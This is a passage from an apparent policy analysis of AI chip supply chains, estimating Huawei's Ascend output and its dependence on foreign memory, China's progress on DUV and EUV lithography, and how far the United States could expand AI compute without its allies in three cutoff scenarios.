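Huawei doesn't publish its accelerator output, so outsiders estimate it from the supply of parts. Epoch AI estimates production at 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million accelerators from NVIDIA in 2026. NVIDIA's are also far more powerful. In H100 equivalents (the H100 is an NVIDIA accelerator from 2022), Huawei's 2026 output is 880,000 and NVIDIA's is 23 million. Huawei's share is just under 4 per cent, and at most 6 per cent within Epoch AI's range.

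Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports an internal target of up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including dies in stock. A die is a single piece of silicon, and the main Ascend models contain two logic dies each, so this would be enough for only about 800,000 accelerators. Epoch AI's higher estimate is probably more accurate, because it agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units, and the internal target is older.

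The source of the memory is more revealing than the total. Epoch AI divides the 1.5 million accelerators like this:

| Model | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is probably not HBM, possibly from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

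Huawei's compute in 2026 comes to about 880,000 H100 equivalents. An Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, so the 1.07 million Ascend 950s account for about 535,000 of the total. The older 910Cs must account for the other 345,000 or so. Together, the 910Cs and the 950DTs with smuggled memory make up more than two-fifths of Huawei's compute, and they depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the stockpile this year.

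Many of the processors in those 910Cs are foreign as well. TSMC made over 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained despite the export controls, according to The Decoder. Those dies were enough for about 1.45 million two-die accelerators, or nearly two years of production at the 2025 rate. Analysts expected this stock to run out within nine months, so SMIC has had to make most of the newer dies.

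Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around these shortages. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. A simple formula shows why smaller dies help a fab with many defects:

Y = e^(−DA)

Y is the share of dies that work, D is the number of defects per square centimetre, and A is the area of a die in square centimetres. If D were 0.2, 26 per cent of the larger dies and 45 per cent of the smaller ones would work. A wafer of smaller dies would give about 70 per cent more working silicon, although each accelerator would contain less of it.

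Huawei also made two versions of the 950 to save HBM for the work that needs it most. The 950PR handles the stage in which an AI model reads a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little movement of data. The 950DT has faster memory for writing the answer. Huawei announced the 950PR's memory as its own HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the cheaper kind used in phones. Huawei was designing around a missing input, much as the builders of Liberty ships did when they used an old-fashioned engine.

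Accounts of the main bottleneck differ. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have enough capacity for Huawei by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI names high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the limit. But *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes a scramble for wafers. All three could be right if Huawei gets its wafers first and the other designers compete for what is left.

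The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made by China's CXMT is about two generations behind the best foreign memory. By Epoch AI's estimate, NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its compute could stay at around 1 per cent of NVIDIA's until 2028. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China makes in 2028, its compute would reach about 11 per cent of NVIDIA's. By then, Huawei's weaker processors would also be limiting its compute.

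Chinese companies are more optimistic. Huawei says its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, will be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, and CXMT says its fifth-generation DRAM is in mass production. Both announcements appear in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times. They may well be accurate, but neither includes the number of usable HBM stacks CXMT can make.

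China's chip industry is not short of money or demand. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 90.8 per cent of it came from Chinese customers (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

### Etching tools, photoresist and design software

China has done best in etching and deposition tools. According to the country's semiconductor industry association, domestic firms supplied 35 per cent of all the equipment Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier and above the government's 30 per cent target. The toolmaker Naura had revenue of 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 and 27.14 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

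Sales figures like these don't measure how good the machines are. Fortune reported in November 2024 that engineers on at least one trial line had replaced Chinese tools with foreign ones to get a reasonable output. The tools have probably improved since. The memory maker YMTC bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 controls, and is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). But YMTC makes flash memory for storage, and making it relies more on etching and deposition than on the finest lithography.

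China is far less self-sufficient in photoresist. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the market for the resist that immersion scanners use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James 2026). AI Futures Project gives a similar figure for older DUV resists and reports that Chinese work on EUV resist has barely begun. A ban on photoresist exports could therefore stop SMIC's advanced lines as soon as its stocks ran out or expired, even if those lines used Chinese etching machines.

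Design software is harder to judge by market share, because a program keeps working after its supplier stops selling it. Losing the supplier causes problems later, when a fab introduces a new process and designers need updated tools to match. In March 2026 the head of Empyrean, a Chinese maker of design software, joined the heads of Naura and YMTC and a co-founder of SMIC in calling the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They wanted the government to consolidate it.

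| Input | Latest domestic share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All fab equipment | 35% of purchases in 2025 | Chinese industry association |
| Etching and deposition tools | Over 40% | Chinese industry association |
| Measuring tools | 25% | Chinese industry association |
| Lithography tools | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging | Chinese industry association |
| Photoresist for immersion DUV | Under 1% | Outside estimates |
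| Key parts in SMEE's newest chipmaking scanners | Over 90% | Company claim |
| Parts in Langdao Silex's EUV light source | 90% | Company claim |

The two highest figures for local sourcing are the least informative. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that SMEE, a state-backed scanner maker founded in 2002, claimed the 90 per cent figure in November 2026. A scanner could have 90 per cent Chinese parts and still need a foreign lens. A high percentage is also easier to reach in less demanding machines, such as the packaging tools that have mainly made up SMEE's sales so far.

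### China's own immersion scanners

In July 2026 Reuters reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun mass production of immersion DUV scanners. The company planned to build only about 5 machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), while ASML delivers about 130 in a typical year. The reports rest on unnamed sources, and Aishengna has published nothing about its operations.

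Aishengna absorbed engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. Yuliangsheng had earlier built a prototype that SMIC began testing in 2025, and reporters compared it with a machine ASML introduced in 2008. Aishengna's new scanner can reportedly print 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure and reach 7 nanometres with multi-patterning. It needs more testing, and its first customers will evaluate its performance rather than make chips in volume. JP Morgan's analysts warned that building a handful of scanners is different from building ones a fab can rely on over thousands of wafers.

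Many critical components of China's domestic scanner still come from Japan. Late deliveries of parts reportedly held the 2026 output to about five machines, so foreign suppliers a tier or two back in the supply chain can still limit production. The investment bank UBS expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion scanners in two to five years. AI Futures Project's estimates for a harder milestone, large-scale commercial production of 7-nanometre chips on Chinese scanners, range from 2032 to 2038.

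### The Shenzhen prototype

China's EUV project is much more secret. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype machine early that year. It filled almost an entire factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

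The team included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. People familiar with the project told Reuters that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components from EUV and DUV machines. Cameras filmed each desk, and the graduates earned bonuses when they succeeded. The project also used parts from old ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Huawei coordinated a network of companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers.

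Mirrors were the main weakness, because the team could not get optics as good as Zeiss's. Even an excellent EUV mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the light, so 2.8 per cent is left after ten mirrors. If each mirror reflected 65 per cent, only 1.3 per cent would be left, and the scanner would need twice as much light to work at the same speed.

### A 15-watt light source

In October 2026, Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024 by a laboratory at Tsinghua University, showed a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light source with an output of just over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company needs another three to five years to commercialize it. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles.

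ASML's production machines have sources of about 600 watts, 40 times as powerful as a 15-watt source. Photoresist needs a fixed dose of light, so the source's power determines how quickly a scanner can expose wafers. If a 600-watt source exposed a wafer in 10 seconds, a 15-watt source with the same mirrors and resist would take nearly 7 minutes. That may be good enough for testing mirrors and resists, but it is far too slow for volume production.

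Other Chinese groups are further ahead on some measures. A team at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different method, using an electrical discharge. Another team, led by former ASML scientist Lin Nan, has built a source that converts 3.42 per cent of its laser's energy into usable EUV light, but a commercial source needs about 5.5 per cent. None of these results shows that a source can run for months in a fab without breaking down or coating the mirrors with tin.

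### When China might make EUV chips in volume

The Shenzhen prototype surprised many observers. It could already produce EUV light in April 2025, when ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who works at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that the project was clearly feasible and that only its timing was uncertain. His colleague Dylan Patel predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV scanners and a pre-commercial EUV scanner by 2030.

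UBS, however, thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV tools within a decade, and compares its current abilities with ASML's in about 2004. Korean specialists cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) suggest political reasons for publicizing prototypes. Ahn Jin-ho, who researches EUV at Hanyang University, thinks China may want to persuade the United States that US export controls are pointless. He says China caused a stir with a DUV scanner a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

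AI Futures Project judges that the Shenzhen prototype is roughly equivalent to demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began commercial 5-nanometre production with EUV 12 to 14 years later, in 2020. If China takes the same time from 2025, it would reach that stage between 2037 and 2039. A second calculation, which starts from the beginning of each country's EUV programme, gives 2038 to 2044.

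These dates are based on the history of one company, ASML, and there are good reasons to expect China to beat them. ASML's engineers tried xenon as the fuel for their light source before they settled on tin, and China can start with tin. China also has AI tools for writing software and running simulations that ASML lacked, though AI Futures Project treats their effect as a major uncertainty. But ASML had Zeiss, Trumpf and the world's best chipmakers to work with. Gilli and colleagues stress how hard it is to make all the parts work together, and they doubt that stolen blueprints or recruited engineers can supply more than a fraction of the knowledge needed.

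Much of the disagreement over when China will have EUV lithography comes from treating different milestones as one. China could produce a few working chips on a laboratory machine by 2030, which would be impressive, and still have no commercial EUV scanner before the late 2030s. ASML took from 2001 to 2019 to get from a working prototype to commercial chips. China will probably be quicker, but its prototype has yet to expose a wafer, so large-scale production before the early 2030s looks very unlikely.

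### Why China is an imperfect test

China has had an easier task in several ways than a blockaded country would. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and SMIC's advanced production still depends on its ASML scanners. China accounted for 41 per cent of ASML's system sales in 2024 and about 16 per cent of its total sales in the first half of 2026. It can also still buy foreign photoresist.

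The controls also came in stages, which gave Chinese companies time to prepare. Huawei stockpiled processors and memory, and fabs bought machines before each new restriction took effect. When supplies stopped, buyers turned to smugglers, intermediaries and second-hand auctions. The United States could stockpile before a crisis too, but there might be no second-hand market in EUV parts during a war.

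China's supply of foreign-trained people would be hard to replicate quickly. SMIC's co-chief executive Liang Mong Song had worked at TSMC and Samsung, and he and the engineers he brought with him made SMIC a serious competitor. Some of the EUV team trained at ASML. The team also had a finished machine to imitate, much as Packard's engineers had a finished Merlin engine, although Packard had Rolls-Royce's permission.

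An American effort might progress faster than China's for other reasons. China began with weak suppliers in almost every tier, while the United States has leading makers of etching tools, inspection tools and design software, as well as the San Diego plant that develops ASML's light source. Chinese fabs could also choose a better foreign machine whenever the controls allowed it, so domestic toolmakers had few chances to improve. A complete cutoff would have forced fabs to use Chinese scanners years earlier, but it would also have left China without most of its advanced chips in the meantime.

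Under the MATCH Act, SMIC would have to keep its existing scanners running without ASML's engineers or official spare parts. Chinese fabs have already begun repairing old machines with independent technicians and grey-market parts.

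## Estimates and scenarios: could the United States expand compute without its allies?

Chinese companies have been replacing foreign suppliers one at a time while still buying from many of the others. No country has tried to run a leading-edge chip industry after losing all its foreign suppliers at once, so the evidence on what the United States could do alone consists of cost estimates, construction plans and forecasts. Of the things the United States would need, money looks the easiest to obtain.

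### The price of self-sufficiency

The usual source for the cost of self-sufficiency is a Boston Consulting Group study for the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip industry's trade body. Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021) imagined each major region building a complete chip industry of its own. Local firms would supply everything from design software to packaging, and local plants would make as many chips as the region's buyers used in 2019.

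Building all this would have cost $900 billion to $1.225 trillion worldwide. About $800 billion of that was for plants that make materials, process wafers and package chips. The other $130 billion to $400 billion was for the 5 to 15 years of research that new designers, software firms and toolmakers would need before they had competitive products to sell. The low end of the range is mostly based on one local firm for each activity, and the high end on three. Running costs would also rise by $45 billion to $125 billion a year. The upper figure is nearly equal to the industry's entire 2019 profit of $126 billion, so the study expected chip prices to rise by 35 to 65 per cent.

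The American share of the initial cost was $350 billion to $420 billion, mostly for factories. The study also gives a ten-year cost of more than $1 trillion, including over $400 billion in government incentives. This second figure covers only manufacturing, but it includes ten years of running costs and assumes the higher demand expected in 2030.

A rich country could pay either sum. The smaller one is well below what five American technology companies plan to spend on capital projects in 2026.

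The 2021 estimate now looks low, even though its sponsors had reasons to make full self-sufficiency look expensive. SIA's members sell all over the world, and the study recommended a $50 billion subsidy programme instead of self-sufficiency. But TSMC alone plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona, which is 63 to 76 per cent of the estimate for the entire American supply chain, and its plants there will still need Dutch scanners and Japanese photoresist.

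In *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a follow-up for SIA, Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues (2024) repeat the 2021 figures for what global trade saves and warn that full self-sufficiency would add cost and make supplies less secure. They mainly forecast what ordinary subsidies will achieve. They expect American fab capacity to triple between 2022 and 2032, which would raise the country's share of world capacity from 10 to 14 per cent. Its share of logic chips more advanced than 10 nanometres would rise from zero to 28 per cent, and its share of DRAM from 3 to 9 per cent.

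This forecast came before TSMC added $200 billion to its American plans, so it may be too low for logic chips. But tripling in ten years means growing about 12 per cent a year, while American aircraft deliveries grew 16-fold in four years.

### What the money leaves out

Varas and colleagues explicitly do not consider whether anyone could carry out such a plan. Their total has no allowance for failed projects, although some of the money would certainly go to suppliers that never deliver. It also assumes that firms could keep their costs at present levels after losing most of their customers.

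Another weakness of the low estimate is that, with one local firm for each activity, the country would replace foreign single-source inputs with domestic ones. The government could at least direct those firms, but a fire or a bad batch would do as much damage as before.

TSMC had not begun 5-nanometre production in 2019, so an industry built to meet that year's demand could not make NVIDIA's Rubin.

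Small inputs are also easy to miss in spending totals. Varas and colleagues count as many as 300 inputs to fabrication and more than 50 classes of equipment. One input is C4F6, a gas that fabs use to etch flash memory and some advanced logic chips. World sales were only about $250 million in 2019, and suppliers in Japan, Russia and South Korea provided 88 per cent. A fab that has tuned its process to C4F6 can't switch to another gas. By the study's estimate, losing any one of the three main suppliers could cost makers of flash memory $10 billion to $18 billion in sales, and new capacity would take two to three years. An American C4F6 plant would cost very little compared with a fab, but someone would have to recognize the need and start building years ahead.

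Each new fab also needs 3,000 to 6,000 workers, most of them skilled technicians. Higher wages can attract workers from other fabs, but that does not increase the total number available.

### American plants at the end of 2026

The United States now makes advanced logic chips in volume. TSMC's first fab in Phoenix has produced 4-nanometre chips since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the plant is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. TSMC announced the project in 2020 and took more than four years to reach volume production.

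A finished fab building can stand for more than a year before it makes chips in volume. Builders finished the structure of TSMC's second Arizona fab in 2025. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, expected the first machines to go in during the last quarter of 2026. TSMC aims to make 3-nanometre chips there in volume from the second half of 2027. The third fab should get its machines in September 2027 and start volume production by the end of the decade. The fourth was fully booked before construction began, according to CNAS. TSMC broke ground on the fifth on 4 December 2026 and gave no production date.

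AMD has validated general-purpose server processors in Phoenix and plans to make newer ones there on TSMC's 2-nanometre process (AMD, 2026). AI accelerators also need advanced packaging. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026, so for now accelerator chips made in Phoenix would normally have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

Intel has advanced logic fabs in Chandler, Arizona, and a packaging plant in Rio Rancho, New Mexico. These plants could matter a great deal in a crisis, because Intel develops its own processes and doesn't depend on a parent company abroad. But Intel buys its EUV scanners from ASML, as all other chipmakers that use them do, and NVIDIA would have to redo its chip layouts to use Intel's process.

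Memory is the weakest part. Varadarajan and colleagues list new Micron fabs in Boise, Idaho, and Clay, New York, but still expect the United States to have only 9 per cent of world DRAM capacity in 2032. They also list an SK hynix plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, but it is for packaging and testing memory chips made elsewhere.

| Step | American sites | Position | Main imports |
|---|---|---|---|
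| Logic (TSMC) | Phoenix | 4-nanometre chips in volume; 3-nanometre due in late 2027 | EUV scanners, photoresist, Taiwanese expertise |
| Logic (Intel) | Chandler | Own advanced process; few outside designs | EUV scanners, photoresist |
| Advanced packaging | Phoenix (TSMC), Rio Rancho (Intel), Peoria (Amkor, planned in 2024) | TSMC's plant in early construction | Substrates, insulating film, glass cloth |
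| HBM | Boise and Clay (Micron), West Lafayette (SK hynix) | 3% of world DRAM capacity in 2022 | Memory chips, EUV scanners |

Some suppliers are following the fabs. GlobalWafers chose Texas for a new silicon-wafer plant, Hemlock Semiconductor has expanded polysilicon production in Michigan, and Calumet planned a small substrate factory there. Suppliers of bulky, well-understood materials gain most from moving because they save on transport. Makers of EUV photoresist have less reason to come. Varadarajan and colleagues explain that they worry about leaking their recipes and keeping quality high far from their main plants.

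American subsidies do little to change this. The government offers a 35 per cent tax credit for fabs and equipment factories, but only if construction begins by 31 December 2026, according to SEMI (2026), a trade body for chip suppliers. Producers of design software, chemicals and materials such as photoresist don't currently qualify, and SEMI wants Congress to include them.

### Forecasts of a national AI project

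The most detailed forecast of an American crash programme is about buying accelerators rather than making them. Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that by the end of 2027 a national project could assemble 27 million H100 equivalents and complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. The run would be about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's.

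The headline figure lies between two estimates. The first is based on an Apollo-scale budget of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 per cent spent on hardware. If a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing speed each year and the accelerators run for 100 days at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, this budget gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The second extrapolates from the growth of NVIDIA's sales to American customers, which gives the 27 million H100 equivalents and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

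Both methods assume that deliveries will continue at the expected price, although Berg and Ho concede that a war over Taiwan could interrupt them. The methods also leave out how such large, sudden government purchases would affect prices. Prices have already departed from the assumption. CNAS found that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier.

The deadline increases the dependence on existing suppliers. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that a major upgrade to an existing fab takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months to get machines from ASML, and that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years. A project that started in July 2025 had two and a half years, so almost all its chips would have had to come from plants that were already running or under construction. Most of those were in Taiwan and South Korea.

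The estimate now looks modest if allied suppliers are working normally. By Epoch AI's later count, NVIDIA is shipping 23 million H100 equivalents worldwide in 2026 alone. This is good evidence that the existing supply chain can grow very fast, but not evidence of how fast an American one could.

In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt look at manufacturing directly and conclude that a shortage of skilled people will probably keep the world's cumulative computing capacity below 10³⁶ FLOP by 2034, though they think a large expansion is plausible. If 27 million H100s ran at full speed for a year, they would perform about 8.5 × 10²⁹ operations, less than a millionth of that limit. The limit may rule out some forecasts of very rapid AI progress, but a national project could multiply its compute many times without coming near it. The shortage of skilled people is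 more relevant here, because a country cut off from its allies would also lose access to most of the world's experienced chip engineers.

### How far emergency powers reach

Berg and Ho expect a national project to rely on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president put government orders first, allocate scarce materials, and offer loans or purchase guarantees to companies that expand production. The government used it more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. Berg and Ho suggest using it to prioritise orders of power equipment for data centres and to requisition electricity from nearby plants.

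The government could also use the law to change what American fabs make. TSMC Arizona is foreign-owned but operates on American soil, so the government could order it to make accelerators before iPhone chips. It could also tell Applied Materials which customers should get etching machines first, and do the same for Micron's memory.

American courts can punish an American company that ignores a priority order, but they have no such power over Nittobo's weaving mills in Japan or ASML's assembly plants in the Netherlands. The Controlled Materials Plan could pass metal allotments down through successive tiers of suppliers because nearly all of them were in the United States. An order for AI accelerators would leave American jurisdiction within one or two tiers.

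Withholding American parts and software from these firms would backfire. The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments could order their firms to serve American customers first, but the United States would then depend on its allies' emergency powers as well as its own.

### Three worked cases

What a mobilization could achieve depends on which suppliers remain. The rough estimates below all assume that normal output is 23 million H100 equivalents a year, NVIDIA's estimated total for 2026, and that the United States starts with 27 million already installed, Berg and Ho's figure. They also assume that 5 to 10 per cent of accelerators fail or go out of use each year, that electricity is plentiful, and that nobody has built up a special stockpile.

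| | Allies cooperate | Taiwan is lost | All foreign inputs stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New H100 equivalents in the first year | 23–46 million, worldwide | 1.2–2.3 million | 0–0.7 million |
| First input to run short | Memory | Advanced packaging | HBM |
| Next limits | Logic wafers, glass cloth | Logic wafers, substrates | Photoresist, substrates, scanner parts |

The government could also put all existing accelerators under one organisation. This would not increase the country's total compute, but Berg and Ho estimate that it would give the largest AI project four to five times as much as it had before, equivalent to about a year of normal growth. The gain would come only once, and it would take compute away from every other user of those accelerators.

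### If the allies cooperate

In the first year, a mobilization could do little except divert chips from other products. CNAS reports that AI already takes most of the world's DRAM. If AI's share is 50 to 70 per cent, giving it all the rest would multiply accelerator output by 1.4 to 2, to at most 46 million H100 equivalents. The true gain would be smaller, because phones and computers would still need some memory and ordinary DRAM lines can't switch to HBM at once. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines are also full, so the extra logic wafers would have to come out of phone makers' share.

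After that, output would depend on how fast suppliers could build. Many have deliberately limited their investment. CNAS found that TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though demand for AI was soaring. They were wary of another glut, because earlier ones had helped reduce the number of significant memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether the demand would last.

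If the United States guaranteed to buy the output of new fabs for ten years, their owners could build without fear of another glut. The government did much the same during World War II when it paid for aircraft-engine plants that no company would have risked building itself.

The wartime record gives a rough idea of the gain. Nittobo plans to expand its glass-cloth capacity by about 38 per cent a year, which would multiply output by 2.6 in three years. Denain and Rivière found that demand shocks multiplied growth rates by 1.4 to 2.2 in their most comparable cases. If Nittobo's growth rate rose as much, its output would reach 3.6 to 6.2 times its current level in three years. Compute could grow faster than that, because each new generation of accelerators does more work per package. But if an upgrade takes two years, as Epoch AI estimates, a mobilization in 2027 would have little effect on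 fab output before 2029.

### If Taiwan is lost

If a war or blockade stopped all exports from Taiwan while Japan, South Korea and Europe kept trading, the United States would still have substantial capacity to make logic chips. When TSMC announced its first Arizona fab, it planned to process 20,000 wafers a month there. At that rate, the fab could make 7 million to 12 million processors the size of an H100 a year, if it made nothing else and each wafer yielded 30 to 50 good ones. NVIDIA already has designs for this generation of process.

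Very few of those processors could become accelerators. TSMC does about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, almost all of it in Taiwan, and some smaller competitors are there too. If 5 to 10 per cent of the world's packaging capacity survived, it could package only 1.2 to 2.3 million H100 equivalents a year. South Korea would have more HBM than anyone could use.

Packaging is also one of the easier steps to rebuild. If Intel, Samsung and Amkor matched TSMC's near-fivefold growth over two years, they would then be packaging 6 million to 12 million H100 equivalents a year, roughly as many as the Arizona fab could supply. They might struggle to find enough substrates, since the largest maker, Unimicron, is Taiwanese. Designers could avoid part of the problem by using ordinary memory and simpler packaging, as Huawei has done, but their accelerators would be slower.

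This estimate could be too high because it assumes that the Arizona fab could maintain its yields without help from engineers in Taiwan. It also leaves out all the other chips in a data centre. One AI server rack contains more than 4,500 packaged chips, according to SIA figures reported by I-Connect007, and many of the networking and power chips have Taiwanese suppliers.

Full recovery would take longer. Before the AI boom, Varas and colleagues estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries would require at least three years and $350 billion. Until then, the United States and its remaining allies would produce much less than before the war. But the installed accelerators would still be running, and even 1.2 million new ones a year would replace most of those that failed at the lower failure rate of 5 per cent.

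### If every foreign input stops

HBM would run out almost immediately in a complete cutoff. The United States had 3 per cent of the world's DRAM capacity in 2022. If AI now uses 50 to 70 per cent of all DRAM, American fabs could replace at most 4 to 6 per cent of that amount, enough for 1 million to 1.4 million H100 equivalents a year. That assumes Micron could convert every American line to HBM, which is very optimistic.

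The fabs have only one to six months of important materials in stock, so they could not sustain this production for a year. Six months of production at the highest rate would yield 700,000 H100 equivalents, about 3 per cent of NVIDIA's output in 2026. If Micron could not convert its lines before the materials ran out, the total would be close to zero.

If processors used ordinary memory, the logic fabs could make them until photoresist or substrates ran out. The United States would then need its own versions of both. The scanners would last longer, but the country could not replace them. Even the scanner's light source, which comes from San Diego, is largely European, with Europe accounting for three-quarters of its cost, as Varas and colleagues note.

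The number of working accelerators would therefore fall. If 5 to 10 per cent failed each year, the original 27 million would fall to between 20 million and 23 million after three years, and new production would barely slow the decline.

Consolidation would matter more here than in either of the other cases. The same accelerators could do one very large training run in a few months, or one twice as large in twice the time. More efficient software would also let them do more. A country in this position could still have the most powerful AI in the world for some time because it had bought many accelerators before the cutoff.

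How long the United States would take to start making new scanners is very uncertain. Varas and colleagues estimate that new equipment makers would need 5 to 15 years of research, which is a reasonable range for scanners. The United States might move faster because it has ASML's light-source engineers and several leading toolmakers. It might also move slower, because the estimate assumes that new firms can still buy whatever they need while they learn.

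### Could AI replace the missing suppliers faster?

All these estimates assume that people do the engineering. Advanced AI could change that, and the United States would have millions of accelerators to run it on. If a shortage of skilled engineers is the limit, as Negele and colleagues argue, AI that could do their work would address it directly. Separate teams of AI engineers could work on mirrors, photoresist and glass cloth at the same time without competing for the same few specialists.

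AI might also help with manual work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) suggests that workers could wear cameras and microphones while an AI system watched and told them what to do. It estimates that better guidance could double what each worker produces, better management could triple what each firm produces, and former office workers could double the manual workforce, together raising physical output about tenfold. Robots would later take over, and their numbers would at first double about once a year. A new lens polisher with an expert AI system watching every movement might learn in months what now takes years, which would address the problem of tacit knowledge.

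Forethought describes its estimate as rough, and the tenfold gain applies to the economy as a whole. Leading-edge fabs already run day and night with little manual work, so their output depends on how many machines they have and how many of their chips work. Doubling the staff would do little to increase either. The gain would be larger in the workshops that make parts for new machines.

The main objection from chip engineering is that engineers have to learn by making wafers. Manufacturing steps affect one another in ways engineers can't fully simulate. A small change early on may cause a defect hundreds of steps later that nobody finds until the wafer is finished. Suppose a new process needs eight rounds of trials, each taking three months in the fab and one month of analysis. The work would take 32 months, or 24 if AI did the analysis instantly. AI could save more time by choosing better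 experiments or running several at once, but each extra batch takes up machines that could be making chips.

Fabs also have to wait for equipment, and better planning can't shorten the wait for a scanner much unless ASML and its suppliers speed up too. In a complete cutoff, the scanner would never arrive, so AI would have to help build a replacement and then run it for months to find out which parts wear out.

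How much AI helps therefore depends on how much of the work is physical. Suppose replacing a supplier would take ten years without AI, and AI does the design and analysis ten times faster but cannot speed up building and testing. The replacement then takes 4.6 years if physical work makes up 40 per cent of the original ten years, and 8.2 years if it makes up 80 per cent. Applied to the range of 5 to 15 years, the same assumptions give 2.3 to 12.3 years.

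The short end of the range is plausible, and it would completely change the outlook for a blockaded country. AI might simulate a process well enough to skip most trials, or invent a method of printing chips that doesn't need an EUV scanner. The long end is just as plausible, because scanners may need years of testing however good the design is. In the meantime, the AI engineers would be running on accelerators that the country could not replace and that the armed forces and the rest of the economy would also want.
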